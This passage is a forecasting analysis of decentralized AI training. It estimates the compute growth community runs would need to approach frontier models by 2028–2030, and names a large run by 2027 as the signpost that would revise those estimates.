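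To be two years behind at the end of 2028, a community would have to match Fable 5.2. If that takes roughly 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, decentralized runs would have to grow 14-fold to 32-fold a year. Published improvements could considerably lower the growth required, but a group would also need far more reinforcement learning than any community has done. Training on one cluster has better odds because a government could pay for it. The chances rise only a little by 2030, since the frontier will have advanced by then and may be advancing faster.

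Models for everyday uses need much less computation than frontier models. Compared with Covenant-72B, Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 times as much computation and Apertus 70B took 13 times as much. A useful tutor or translator probably falls somewhere in that range. Even if their computation grew only 2.8-fold a year, decentralized runs would reach the top of the range in two and a half years. The main reason to doubt this will happen is that nobody may bother while better models are free to download. Communities can already have a useful tutor or translator by building on released weights.

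A single large training run by a decentralized network would change these estimates. The run would have to reach about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and finish by the end of 2027 to show that 5-fold growth had returned. If no run comes close to that size by then, the chance of a scattered network coming within two years of the frontier by 2030 would be at or below the bottom of its estimated range.
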